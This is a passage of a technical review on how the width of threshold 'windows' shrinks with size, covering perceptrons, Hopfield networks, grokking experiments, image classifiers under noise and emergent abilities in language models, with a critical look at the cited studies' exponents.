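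This does not contradict the N^(−1/2) limit on how fast a window can narrow, because here the experimenter sets the number of constraints exactly. Wilson's version also applies when the number is fixed, but it relies on idle constraints, which cannot affect the answer. In the symmetric perceptron, every constraint involves every weight, so none is idle.

The ordinary binary perceptron has no idle patterns either, yet mathematicians expect its window to be √N patterns wide. Altschuler reports Ding and Sun's explanation that the average of all the solutions varies from sample to sample. In the symmetric perceptron, the average is always zero because reversing every weight turns any solution into another solution.

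Some of Nadler and Fink's other simulations fit this explanation. They studied *parity machines*, in which the output is the product of the signs of several hidden neurons. Reversing all the weights of two hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged, so the solutions again average to zero. The fitted b was between 0.98 and 1.10. With two hidden neurons, the capacity was 0.992 ± 0.005, close to the limit of 1 that follows from the expected number of solutions. *Committee machines*, in which the hidden neurons vote, lack this symmetry, and their fitted b was 0.78 or 0.87. These networks were as small as the ones in the dispute, so the figures are only suggestive.

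Proofs of this kind remain rare. Altschuler knew of only two other random constraint problems whose window has been proved to be much narrower than N. In one, the window has constant width. In the other, 2-SAT, it has a width of order N^(2/3) constraints, so b = 1/3, the same value as for the giant component of a random network.

### Memories in a Hopfield network

The *Hopfield model* is a network of N neurons that each take the value +1 or −1 and influence one another. To store patterns, the experimenter strengthens the connection between two neurons for every pattern in which they agree and weakens it for every pattern in which they differ. Each neuron then repeatedly adopts the sign of the total influence on it. The memory works if the network stays near a stored pattern when it starts there.

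*Averaging and finite-size analysis for disorder* (Stiefvater, Müller and Kühn, 1996) reports simulations of networks of 1,024 to 5,120 neurons. The simulations tested one particular learning rule, whereas the perceptron's capacity does not depend on the rule used. The control parameter was again α, the number of patterns per neuron. For each network size, the study used between 60 and 200 pattern sets and tested 100 patterns from each set.

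In large networks, the final state nearly always had an overlap with the original pattern of either about 0.95 or about 0.3, with little in between. As N grew, the higher value became dominant below the capacity and the lower one above it, as at a first-order transition. If f is the share of patterns that the network retains, the data fit

f/(1 − f) = exp(a − cN(α − α_c)),

where a and c are constants. This is the S-shaped curve of other first-order transitions, so the width is 4.39/(cN) and b = 1. Between the smallest and largest networks the window should narrow fivefold. Stiefvater and colleagues adopted the formula as a working hypothesis by analogy with ordinary first-order transitions. It fits well, but they did not derive it from the model.

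Stiefvater and colleagues were mainly concerned with how to average over pattern sets. Because f can depend exponentially on N, a few unusual sets can dominate its average. They therefore averaged the logarithm of f/(1 − f), and warned that averaging f first could overestimate the capacity even in extremely large networks. In their data the difference was small: averaging f first gave 0.142, and averaging the logarithm gave 0.141 ± 0.0015. Replica calculations gave about 0.138, roughly two error bars lower. They were inclined to think this gap was real, possibly because the network gets stuck at barriers that the equilibrium theory leaves out.

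The width also depends on the choice of average. If random differences between pattern sets shifted each set's threshold by an amount of order N^(−1/2), the average of f would narrow only as N^(−1/2), even though the curve for each set would narrow as 1/N. Magnets in weak random fields have the same two exponents.

The capacity of a memory can also shift substantially with size. Ladiana (2026), in *Finite-size scaling of hetero-associative retrieval in continuous-signal-driven Ising spin systems*, studied three coupled layers that reconstruct a pattern from a cue in one layer. As the size N grew, the measured capacity rose towards about 0.50, and the remaining gap shrank as N^(−1/2). This exponent describes how the threshold shifts with size and does not measure the threshold's width.

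### Learning a rule from examples

A perceptron can only memorise outputs set by coin tosses. In a different model, a "teacher" perceptron assigns the outputs and a "student" perceptron is trained to reproduce the teacher's rule. The teacher's weights fit every example, so suitable weights always exist and the storage threshold disappears. The order parameter becomes the *generalisation error*, the probability that the student misclassifies a new pattern.

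Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, examined the best possible student. Even in the infinite-size limit, its error falls smoothly from 0.5, approaching 0.442/α when α, the number of examples per weight, is large. The error has fallen by 90% only at about nine examples per weight, however large N is. Buhot and colleagues found that finite networks had slightly lower errors than the limit and that the variation between training sets vanished as N grew. Larger students therefore all follow nearly the same gradual curve, and the fall remains at least several examples per weight wide.

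A rule can still produce a threshold if it hides the information a learner needs at the start. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies inputs with d random components. In its main example, the correct answer is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. Squaring removes the sign, so simple correlations between inputs and answers contain no information about the direction. The control parameter is n/d, the number of training examples per input dimension. A run succeeds if the correlation between the learned direction and the hidden one reaches 0.5.

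The network learns by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. At first it only fits chance patterns in the training data, and the slope of the error becomes small. With enough examples, the error then curves downwards along a direction partly aligned with the hidden one, and descent can follow it, but with too few, no such direction can be distinguished from the noise.

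For a single neuron, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold at n/d ≈ 6.0 with one common response function and 3.6 with another. In simulations with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 input dimensions and 60 runs per point, the success rate of gradient descent rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted value in both cases. They proved where the curvature changes, but only a heuristic argument and these simulations support the claim that this change determines whether gradient descent succeeds. The theorems locate the jump in the infinite-size limit but don't give the exponent with which its width shrinks.

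Finite size can also shift this threshold. Its calculated value rises with the number of training steps before the change in curvature, from 4.35 at the start to 5.85 after ten steps and eventually about 6.05. The time needed to find the hidden direction grows only as the logarithm of d, which is 6.9 for 1,000 dimensions and 8.3 for 4,000. Networks of this size may therefore succeed with slightly fewer examples than the theory predicts they need, and the discrepancy would shrink very slowly as d grows.

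Training time also matters. With 5,000 dimensions, learning took about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 at n/d = 15. The success-rate experiments stopped after at most 1,000 steps, so some runs just above the threshold could count as failures only because they were slow.

In the theory, the jump sharpens as d grows with the number of neurons, m, held fixed, but m affects where the jump lies. The curvature for each neuron contains one term that is never negative and another that can have either sign. When m neurons share the output, the first term shrinks relative to the second as 1/m. This makes downward curvature easier and, by itself, should lower the threshold. But extra neurons also change the errors that enter the second term, so the net shift depends on the task, the response function and the starting weights.

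### The gap to practical networks

Random data are the most obvious simplification. Cover's √N comes from independent outputs, but real examples overlap and follow rules. If every pattern came with 99 exact copies, both the capacity and the width in α would be a hundred times larger, but their ratio would not change, because it depends on the number of weights. A rule that links the outputs can have a larger effect than repetition, and in the teacher–student model it removes the storage threshold altogether.

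The storage models also assume ideal learning, since their capacity depends on whether suitable weights exist, not on whether a training method can find them. Nadler and Fink note that the average learning time diverges near the capacity. For the symmetric perceptron, Altschuler reports that known efficient algorithms fall far short of the best possible solution. In Montanari and Wang's example, the best algorithm needs 0.5 examples per dimension, a twelfth of what the single neuron needs from a random start. A better starting point alone cuts the neuron's requirement about fivefold. The window an experimenter sees can therefore be far from the ideal threshold and need not have the same width exponent.

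Finally, each model has a single task. A practical network learns many tasks that need different amounts of data, and its overall score is the sum of its scores on them. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of these amounts are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The floor of 2.56σ is then 1.28, so the data must increase about 19-fold to take the overall score from 10% to 90% of its rise, even if every task has a perfectly sharp threshold.

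## Do trained neural networks have narrower windows when they are larger?

No exact formula gives the width of a threshold in a practical neural network, so researchers have to measure it by training networks of several sizes, which few have tried. The clearest result comes from image classifiers, whose window narrows slowly as the number of *parameters* (adjustable weights) grows. Several newer studies examine sudden changes in small networks that learn arithmetic, but the two most relevant to the width enlarge the task instead of the network.

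### Image classifiers under noise

Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, tested how much image noise a network can tolerate. They used EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that comes in eight standard sizes. They took networks trained on clean images, mixed random noise into the test images in up to 5,000 steps, and recorded each network's accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly. The control parameter is the number of noise steps, the order parameter is the accuracy, and the size N is the number of parameters in the network.

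The eight standard networks have between 5.3 and 66 million parameters. Seidler and Abel put the critical noise at step 1,846 for all of them. At that step, an image retains about 3% of its original contrast by their noise formula. The larger networks lose accuracy more abruptly, but the effect is weak, and the sizes differ by a factor of only 12. To cover a wider range, Seidler and Abel trained smaller EfficientNets on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The smallest of these networks has about 10,000 parameters, and their sizes span three powers of ten.

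To measure the width, they chose two accuracies equally far from 50%, such as 20% and 80%, and took the distance in noise between the points where the curve crosses them. The widths fell as N^(−0.27), so b = 0.27, and other pairs of accuracies gave much the same result. A tenfold increase in parameters narrows the window by a factor of 1.9, and the thousandfold range of the experiment narrows it by a factor of 6.5. A 10,000-fold increase, which goes beyond the data, would narrow it by a factor of 12, compared with 100 if b were 1/2, as it is for the majority vote.

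The definition of the width may account for part of this narrowing. Very small networks classify badly even without noise, as Seidler and Abel acknowledge, and some presumably never reach 80% accuracy. The paper doesn't mention rescaling each curve to its own maximum. Suppose the accuracy of two networks falls along logistic curves of the same steepness, but one starts at 65% and the other at 95%. Between accuracies of 60% and 40%, the first has a window 2.4 times as wide as the second, because 60% is close to its maximum, where the curve is nearly flat. Larger networks are more accurate on clean images, so their windows could appear narrower even if the steepness never changed. Measuring each window from 10% to 90% of that network's total change in accuracy would avoid the problem.

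The paper also describes the width inconsistently. It defines the width as a distance in noise, but later describes the plotted width as the difference between the two accuracies. The choice of levels fixes that difference, but the plotted values change with size, so the first description is probably right.

The apparent width of the window also depends on the unit used to measure noise. Accuracy collapses between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where the remaining contrast falls from about 35% to 1.7%. A window that looks narrow in steps therefore covers a wide range of image quality.

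EfficientNets grow in depth, width and image resolution at once, so the results don't show which of these causes the narrowing. Seidler and Abel report no repeated training runs and no error bar on the exponent, and they tested only one architecture. They hope an exponent from small networks will hold for a whole class of models, so that engineers can choose a model's size by extrapolation. But they concede they can't yet say which models belong to the class.

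Images also differ in the noise level at which a network starts to misclassify them, which is a reason to expect the window to have a minimum width. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, so it changes over a range of noise at least as wide as the spread of these thresholds. Larger networks may reduce that spread, but not necessarily to zero. One could check this by recording the noise step at which each network first misclassifies each image.

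### The interpolation threshold

Physicists had looked for a different threshold in trained networks some years earlier. Once a network has enough parameters, it can fit all its training examples, even if their labels are random. The point at which this becomes possible is the *interpolation threshold*, the practical counterpart of the perceptron's storage capacity. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared it to jamming, in which loose grains suddenly lock into a solid as their density rises. The number of training examples per parameter, P/N, corresponds to the density. At the threshold, the number of examples that the network fails to fit by the required margin jumps from zero to a finite fraction of N.

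The location of this jump depends on the data. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) trained networks on random data and on handwritten digits, shrinking a large network until it could no longer fit all the data. The threshold depended strongly on the structure of the data and only weakly on the number of layers. They note that it also varies with the starting weights, and expect the variation in P/N to vanish as P and N grow, as it does for jammed particles, but they give no exponent.

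Later work concentrated on the error on new examples near the threshold. Spigler and colleagues had found that this error peaks there, and that the peak disappears if training stops early. As networks grow, the error falls, rises to the peak and falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reviews the jamming account alongside others. According to *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), the peak arises because the size of the network's output diverges near the threshold, and the threshold's location also depends on the scale of the starting weights.

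### Grokking in larger tasks

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks can begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples, and named this *grokking*. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains on a fraction f of the p² possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Typically it soon answers every training pair correctly but fails on the test pairs, and its accuracy on those climbs to nearly 100% only much later.

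Many researchers call this a phase transition. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that a steep curve at one system size cannot establish that a phase transition occurs. They vary the size and apply the tests physicists use to tell a transition from a crossover.

The size variable is p, and the control parameter is the training fraction f. A larger p gives a bigger version of the same task, whereas adding layers or neurons changes the learner. All the values of p are prime, because a composite number allows smaller cycles inside the large one, as the even hours form on a clock. The network is a small two-layer *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, trained for up to 40,000 steps.

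The order parameter describes the network's internal activity instead of its accuracy. For each pair held back from training, the network's second-to-last stage produces a list of 128 numbers. Bi and colleagues calculate how much these lists vary along each of 128 independent directions. They divide the total variance along the five directions that vary most by the total along all the others, and take the logarithm. The result is 0 if those five directions hold half of the variance, and 4.6 if they hold 99%. The order parameter rises when the network replaces a diffuse, memorised representation with a regular one. Using the top three directions led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened the contrast.

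The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 runs for each combination, or 6,500 runs for addition. The change in the order parameter became visibly steeper as p grew. The Binder cumulant curves for different primes crossed near f = 0.39, with a spread of 0.057 and no significant drift with size. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, with 50 runs for each combination. There the curves crossed at f = 0.418, with a spread of 0.019.

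A common crossing is better evidence than steepness alone, but these numbers need care. In the first sweep, the neighbouring fractions were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, so the crossings are interpolated across wide gaps. The second sweep could only find crossings between 0.36 and 0.46, which in itself reduces their spread. It also used larger primes and gave a higher value. The difference may come from the coarse first grid or from a slow drift. All 50 runs at a given prime and fraction share the same training pairs and differ only in their starting weights and the course of training. A crossing between two primes therefore depends partly on which training pairs were drawn for each, and more runs on the same pairs cannot average that out.

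Bi and colleagues next asked whether the fluctuations between runs keep growing with p, as at a transition, or level off, as in a crossover. They fitted the height of the fluctuation peak with two formulas, each with two adjustable numbers: a power of p, and a curve that levels off as 1 − exp(−cp). They compared the fits using the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), a score based on squared error plus a penalty for each adjustable number. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. If each fit used one peak per prime, the levelling curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

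This rules out one particular levelling curve fairly convincingly, but not a crossover that levels off later or more gradually, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of order parameter may also favour the power law. The standard test multiplies the variance between runs by the system's size, but Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of runs. That number is always 50, so the variance itself must be growing with p. The variance of an order parameter with fixed limits, such as accuracy, could not grow indefinitely. Their order parameter is the logarithm of a ratio, which has no upper limit, and its curves also appear to reach higher values for larger primes. Part of the growth in variance may therefore come from the order parameter changing by a larger amount, not from it changing more sharply.

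Whether the transition is first-order or continuous remains open. At a first-order transition, the Binder cumulant typically dips to a negative minimum that deepens with size. Extrapolating the minimum to infinite p gave 0.00 ± 0.16 in the first sweep, which suggests a continuous transition, but −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second. Runs at a first-order transition should also fall into two separate groups, but the runs at the largest primes form only one. A single outlier can also make the cumulant negative. For example, if 49 runs have the value 1 and one has the value 5, the cumulant is −1.05. The negative minimum is therefore weak evidence of a first-order transition when the runs don't form two groups.

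These experiments do not determine the width exponent. Different pairs of primes gave values of 1/ν between 0.5 and 3.0, and Bi and colleagues reasonably leave the exponent out of their conclusions. Their evidence supports the claim that the window narrows as the task grows, but not that it narrows at any particular rate.

### The spread of grokking times

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do report a width exponent for modular addition in a later paper, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They trained a simpler network, with one layer of 500 hidden neurons, on half of all pairs. Their control parameter is training time, measured in *epochs*, or passes through the training data. For each run they recorded the epoch at which accuracy on new pairs first reached 50%, then divided the standard deviation of these epochs across runs by their mean. Over seven values of p and 350 runs,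 this relative spread fell as p^(−1/ν) with ν = 1.40, so b = 0.71 in p. Doubling p divides the spread by 1.6.

This is the spread between runs in the time at which they grok. With p = 97, for example, 30 runs all reached 99% accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. The exponent does not describe the window that Bi and colleagues study, which is the range of training fractions over which grokking becomes possible. The runs of Chen and colleagues differ in both their starting weights and their training pairs, so the spread includes the effect of the data sample.

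The value of ν is fairly stable within the experiment. Chen and colleagues found that the rescaled average accuracy curves for the seven moduli collapsed best at ν = 1.50, and the distributions of switching times at ν = 1.39. These values give b between 0.67 and 0.72. Both estimates of ν come from the same runs, so they could agree even if the runs share an error.

A separate calculation gave 1.444. It adapts the block-averaging argument from the theory of magnets, in which replacing each block of s spins with one spin multiplies the distance to the threshold by s^(1/ν). Hidden neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues first had to invent some:

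1. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons is coupled, from the way the training error responds when both change.
2. They arranged the neurons in a line that puts strongly coupled ones close together.
3. They merged neighbours in pairs, which turned 500 neurons into 250 blocks.
4. They compared the average couplings between near neighbours before and after merging, for networks at slightly different training times and weight decays.

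Small departures from the transition grew by a factor of 1.62 in one direction, which they identified with training time. Since s = 2, 1/ν is the base-2 logarithm of 1.62, or 0.69.

The two values of ν differ by only 3%, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The line of neurons hardly resembles a physical chain, because the closest pairs are on average only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant ones. The calculation determines three numbers for each of two couplings from 65 combinations of training time and weight decay, but its weighting gives five of those combinations about 97% of the influence. The departures along the training-time direction also change sign at every merging, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their simplified description.

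The comparison also depends on two hypotheses that Chen and colleagues state explicitly. The first is that p acts as the length of the system in the same sense as the length of the line of neurons, although p varies while the number of neurons stays at 500. The second is that the variation between runs reflects only the scaling variable, so its distribution has the same shape for every p. The successful collapse supports the second hypothesis, but it would look the same if p narrowed the spread for a reason unrelated to the line of neurons. Chen and colleagues also caution that the physical theory assumes thermal equilibrium, and a set of trained networks is not a system in thermal equilibrium.

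The choice of order parameter can move the centre of the transition by more than this spread. In the runs with p = 97, average accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, but the variance of the total squared weights, which served as the order parameter for most of the other exponents, peaked at epoch 118.

### Exponents for other quantities

Two further studies use the language of finite-size scaling for quantities other than the width. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six runs per size. The networks learned XOR, in which the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. At regular intervals, Wang took the *gradient*, the list of weight changes that would reduce the training error fastest, and placed its entries on an artificial random graph. Entries above a threshold spilled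 over to their neighbours, sometimes in long cascades. The largest cascade grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards, while random gradients gave 0.99.

A rise in D means that large cascades grow faster with network size, but D does not determine how wide the transition is. XOR also has only four inputs, and the networks trained and tested on the same four, so they could not show delayed generalisation. A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), also covers modular addition with p = 59. Because grokking times differ greatly between sizes, it measures time relative to each network's grokking epoch. This makes the cascades comparable, but it removes the spread of grokking times needed to measure the transition's width.

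In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) varied *weight decay*, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero. With too little of it, networks memorise the training pairs and never generalise. In 210 runs of a transformer with 0.82 million parameters, the estimated threshold was a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95% interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Above the threshold, the time to grok grew as weight decay fell towards it, with an exponent of 0.757. Verma calls this exponent ν, but it describes the time to grok and cannot be used as the ν in b = 1/(dν).

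To test the effect of size, Verma compared transformers with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters at three weight decays, with ten runs per combination. Verma rightly calls these data insufficient for a full data collapse, because three weight decays are too few to trace the window. A denser comparison of the two smaller sizes gave overlapping estimates of the threshold and no clear shift.

In the same paper, Verma pooled 280 runs from four arithmetic operations and two network sizes. The share that grokked rose from 7 in 40 to 40 in 40 as weight decay increased 23-fold, from 0.003 to 0.07. The window was narrower for a single operation and a single network of a simpler type, where no runs grokked below 0.05, 3 in 10 did at 0.05, and all 10 did at 0.07. Pooling mixes tasks with different thresholds, which the fits for the medium-sized transformer put between 0.003 and 0.025, though with large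 uncertainties.

### What counts as the size of a network?

Of the studies in the table, only two give an exponent for a width, and these two use different size variables and control parameters.

| Study | Size variable | Range of sizes | Control parameter | Runs | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seidler and Abel | parameters | about 1,000-fold, from 10,000 | noise in test images | no repeats reported | b = 0.27, between fixed accuracies |
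| Bi and colleagues | p | 53 to 397 | training fraction | 6,500 and 3,300 | none; 1/ν between 0.5 and 3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | p | seven values | training time | 350 | b = 0.71, for the spread between runs |
| Wang | parameters | 81 to 2,001 | training time | 48 | D from 0.90 to 1.20, not a width |
| Verma | parameters | 0.82 to 85 million | weight decay | 210, and 90 across sizes | 0.757, for the time to grok |

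Bi and colleagues make a good case against using the number of parameters as the measure of size, since a wider or deeper network may be a different system. For example, Verma found that at a weight decay of 1.0, the smallest transformer grokked reliably, but the largest ended up in a useless state where all its attention heads, the parts that decide which inputs to combine, behaved identically. So a curve through those sizes would mix two kinds of behaviour.

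However, p is the size of the task, so its effect on the width is little evidence of whether a larger network will change more abruptly. Keeping the network fixed while the task grows also makes the network smaller relative to its task. Bi and colleagues expect that at much larger p, the limit on performance could shift from the supply of data to the network's capacity, and the trend in the width might then change.

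Changing p also changes the size of the network and the number of training pairs. The network of Chen and colleagues has 2p inputs, 500 hidden neurons and p outputs, so it has 1,500p parameters. Their exponent b is therefore 0.71 whether size is measured by p or by the number of parameters. It is only 0.36 when size is measured by the number of training pairs, which grows as p². The transformer of Bi and colleagues grows by roughly a fifth between p = 53 and p = 397, because it needs separate weights for each number it can read or produce.

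To compare an exponent with theory, we need to know the number of independent sources of randomness, and none of these counts gives it directly. Each run in Chen and colleagues' experiment draws about p²/2 training pairs at random. If those pairs were the only source of variation and each had a small, independent effect, the relative spread should fall roughly as 1/p. The measured spread falls more slowly, as p^(−0.71), so the pairs' effects may not be independent, the starting weights may contribute, or the networks may be too small to show the final exponent.

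Parameters are not independent units either. Spigler and colleagues define an effective number of parameters, which counts only the directions in which changing the weights changes the output on the training data, so neurons that are never active do not contribute. In their well-initialised networks, this number was smaller than the full parameter count by only one per hidden neuron. But it measures how flexibly a network can fit data, whereas N_eff for a width is the number of independent fluctuations that decide the outcome.

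N_eff can be estimated from the window's width, but only by assuming how the two are related. If the image classifiers' window narrowed as N_eff^(−1/2), as the majority vote's does, then b = 0.27 would mean that N_eff grows as N^0.54. A network with 10,000 times as many parameters would then fluctuate as if it had about 140 times as many independent units. The exponent also depends on what N counts. In a fully connected network of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons per layer, so an exponent of 0.27 in parameters would become 0.54 in neurons per layer, close to the majority vote's 1/2. This match is probably an accident, since EfficientNets do not have a fixed depth, but it shows how easily a choice of N can create agreement with a familiar exponent.

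In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025), N is the size of the network and the control parameter is the strength of its input. The steepest slope grows as one power of N, while the transition point moves towards zero as another. The slope's exponent is larger in magnitude, so the window narrows even relative to its position. Dividing the width by the position still matters, because the shift alone causes part of the absolute narrowing.

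*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) uses the number of training examples as the size and the extent of *pruning* (removing parts of a network) as the control parameter. Its power-law fits gave very large values of ν, and so values of b close to zero. The study interprets these values as a sign of a transition like the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which the correlation length grows exponentially near the threshold. The window of such a transition narrows only as 1/(ln N)², so it shrinks by a factor of four when N grows from a thousand to a million.

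Solvable models suggest that it is better to enlarge the network and its data together. Cover's window sharpens around two patterns per weight only because the experimenter increases the numbers of patterns and weights in proportion. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) takes a similar approach to the largest step size at which training still works. It fixes the ratio between the two dimensions of a matrix while both grow, and the Binder cumulant curves for different sizes then cross at a single point and collapse onto one curve. For grokking, the equivalent would be a grid of experiments that varies p and the number of neurons separately. If the window widths depended on only one of them, or on a fixed combination, that would be the right size variable, which would settle the argument over definitions.

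### Extrapolating from less than a decade

The largest prime used by Bi and colleagues is only 7.5 times the smallest, and in the second sweep the ratio is only 2.7. If 1/ν is between 0.5 and 3.0, the window at p = 397 could be anywhere from 2.7 to 420 times narrower than at p = 53. Bi and colleagues also tried to determine the exponents by data collapse. The squared error between the fitted curves was less than a hundredth of what the error bars predict, and they reasonably suspect that the fit is too flexible for so short a range.

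Even a well-measured exponent would not support a long extrapolation from this range. Suppose the width shrank as p^(−0.71) between 53 and 397. A window that shrinks as 1/p towards a floor could have the same width at both ends and differ by only about 10% in the middle. With 50 runs per size, the error in each width is also about 10%, so it would be hard to tell the two formulas apart from the data. Extrapolating by another factor of two or three would be fairly safe, because the formulas still predict similar widths. But at p = 39,700, a hundred times the top of the range, the power law predicts a window less than a tenth as wide as the other formula does, so the extrapolation would depend almost entirely on whether there is a floor.

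The image classifiers cover three powers of ten, which is much better, but some of the networks are too weak to be useful. The eight standard EfficientNets are networks that people actually use, and they were trained on a different set of images. If the exponent of 0.27 holds for them, the largest network's window should be half as wide as the smallest's. Seidler and Abel describe the scaling among these networks as weak and give no exponent. Measuring the EfficientNets' window widths with the same definition, after rescaling each curve to its own maximum, would test the power law.

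## How wide are the thresholds at which language models gain abilities?

Researchers usually plot what language models can do against the number of parameters or the computation used to train them (*compute*). Three-digit addition is a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes results from 2022 in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of the problems, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%.

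Model size is the control parameter in this apparent threshold. A physicist can sweep a magnet's temperature, then repeat the sweep with a larger magnet. Enlarging a language model only moves it along the horizontal axis, so a curve like the one for addition shows only one window, however steep it is. Finite-size scaling applies only if a second quantity also grows, such as the number of steps in the task or the number of skills it combines.

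### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

P = (1 − e)^k ≈ exp(−ke).

The probability of success, P, is 90% when ke = 0.105 and 10% when ke = 2.30, where k is the number of steps in the task and e is the error rate per step. Success therefore falls from 90% to 10% as the error rate per step rises about 22-fold, and for long tasks this factor hardly depends on k.

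| Steps | Error per step at 90% success | Error per step at 10% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05% | 20.6% | 19.6 |
| 100 | 0.105% | 2.28% | 21.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0105% | 0.230% | 21.8 |

On a logarithmic axis, the window stays 1.34 *decades* (factors of ten) wide as k grows. On a linear axis in e, its width shrinks as 2.2/k, which looks like a width exponent of 1. But the midpoint, 0.69/k, shrinks at the same rate, so the window never narrows relative to its position.

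If the error per step falls as compute^(−a), success rises from 10% to 90% over 1.34/a decades of compute. With a = 0.5 this is 2.7 decades, or a factor of about 480. The midpoint is proportional to k^(1/a), where k is the number of steps, so in this case a task with ten times as many steps needs a hundred times as much compute to reach its midpoint, but the rise still spans a factor of 480. The steps don't have to be equally hard. As long as each error is small, success depends only on the sum of the errors, and if they all fall as the same power of compute, the width is unchanged.

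The addition results fit this picture fairly well. Since P ≈ exp(−ke), the expected number of mistakes per problem is −ln P, which is 4.6 for the smallest of the three models and 0.22 for the largest. In a power law through these two points, mistakes fall as the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.9. This predicts a score of 10% for the middle model, which scored 8%. The rise from 1% to 80% therefore doesn't require a threshold inside the network. Three models cannot establish a power law, but if this one holds, the window is about 1.5 decades wide, a 31-fold increase in parameters.

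The exponent a has to come from the task itself. A model's test loss, its average error in predicting text, falls only as compute to the power −0.05, according to a figure that Sun and Haghighat (2025) quote in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*. If the errors on individual steps fell that slowly, the window would be 27 decades wide.

### When more parts do narrow the window

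The k-step task leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose instead that it succeeds as long as at most a tenth of the steps go wrong, because a checking procedure can repair that many. The threshold is then at e = 0.1 for every k. The share of wrong steps fluctuates by about 0.3/√k, so

w ≈ 0.77/√k.

With 100 steps, success falls from 90% to 10% as the error per step rises from about 6% to 14%. With 10,000 steps, the same drop occurs as the error rises from 9.6% to 10.4%. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, a width exponent of 1/2, as in the majority vote and the best error-correcting codes.

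Giving a model more attempts at a task moves the threshold to a lower success rate per attempt but doesn't narrow the window. If the model makes m attempts and one success is enough, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is the k-step formula with success and failure exchanged, so the window is again 1.34 decades wide, now in p. The window narrows when the outcome depends on whether the share of good parts exceeds a fixed fraction, such as a half or nine tenths, and the parts fail mostly independently. Requiring every part to work, or only one, leaves the width on a logarithmic axis unchanged.

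### Connecting concepts

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tracked how a threshold changed as they enlarged a task. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. The classes determine which combinations make sense, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Each entity was linked to only a random 15% of the properties in its class, so a network that has learned the classes can also combine an entity with properties that never appeared with that entity in training. Every training step used fresh sentences, so the number of steps measures the amount of data.

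The networks learned grammar within about 100 steps and learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together at about 1,000 steps. After roughly 10,000 steps, they began to improve steadily at matching entities with descriptions, including new combinations.

Lubana and colleagues explain this last change as percolation. They draw a link between an entity and a property once the network has seen them together. If there are E entities and K properties, and each possible link is present with probability p, an entity has pK properties on average and each of these leads to about pE further entities. A large cluster forms once this chain sustains itself, which happens when

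p²EK = 1, or p = 1/√(EK).

At that point, about √(EK) links are present. With E = 900 entities and K = 18,000 properties, this is about 4,000 of the 16 million possible pairs. Because the network is trained on more links as training continues, quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of steps needed.

The experiment confirmed this for the most direct measures, the accuracy of descriptions and the probability that the network gave to valid ones. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, K, and divided the training steps by √K, the transition points for different K coincided on both measures. The threshold for unscrambling sentences, a task that uses the same knowledge, instead moved as K^1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 with twice as many entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, so the model predicts when the network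 learns the underlying structure but not when a skill that depends on it appears.

These results describe how the threshold shifts. Lubana and colleagues mention that a percolation transition sharpens as the number of components grows, but they don't report widths for different values of K. They describe the learning curves as extremely consistent in shape, which suggests that any narrowing on their logarithmic axis was small.

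The theory itself allows only limited narrowing. Let u be the share of entities in the largest cluster and v the share of properties. A node is outside the cluster only if none of its links lead into it, so in a very large random graph

u = 1 − exp(−pKv) and v = 1 − exp(−pEu).

With 20 properties per entity, as in the experiment, the share of connected pairs, uv, reaches 10% when p is about 1.3 times its threshold value and 90% when p is about 10 times that value. Even in an infinitely large language, where the onset is perfectly sharp, most of the improvement, from 10% to 90%, takes about an eightfold increase in p.

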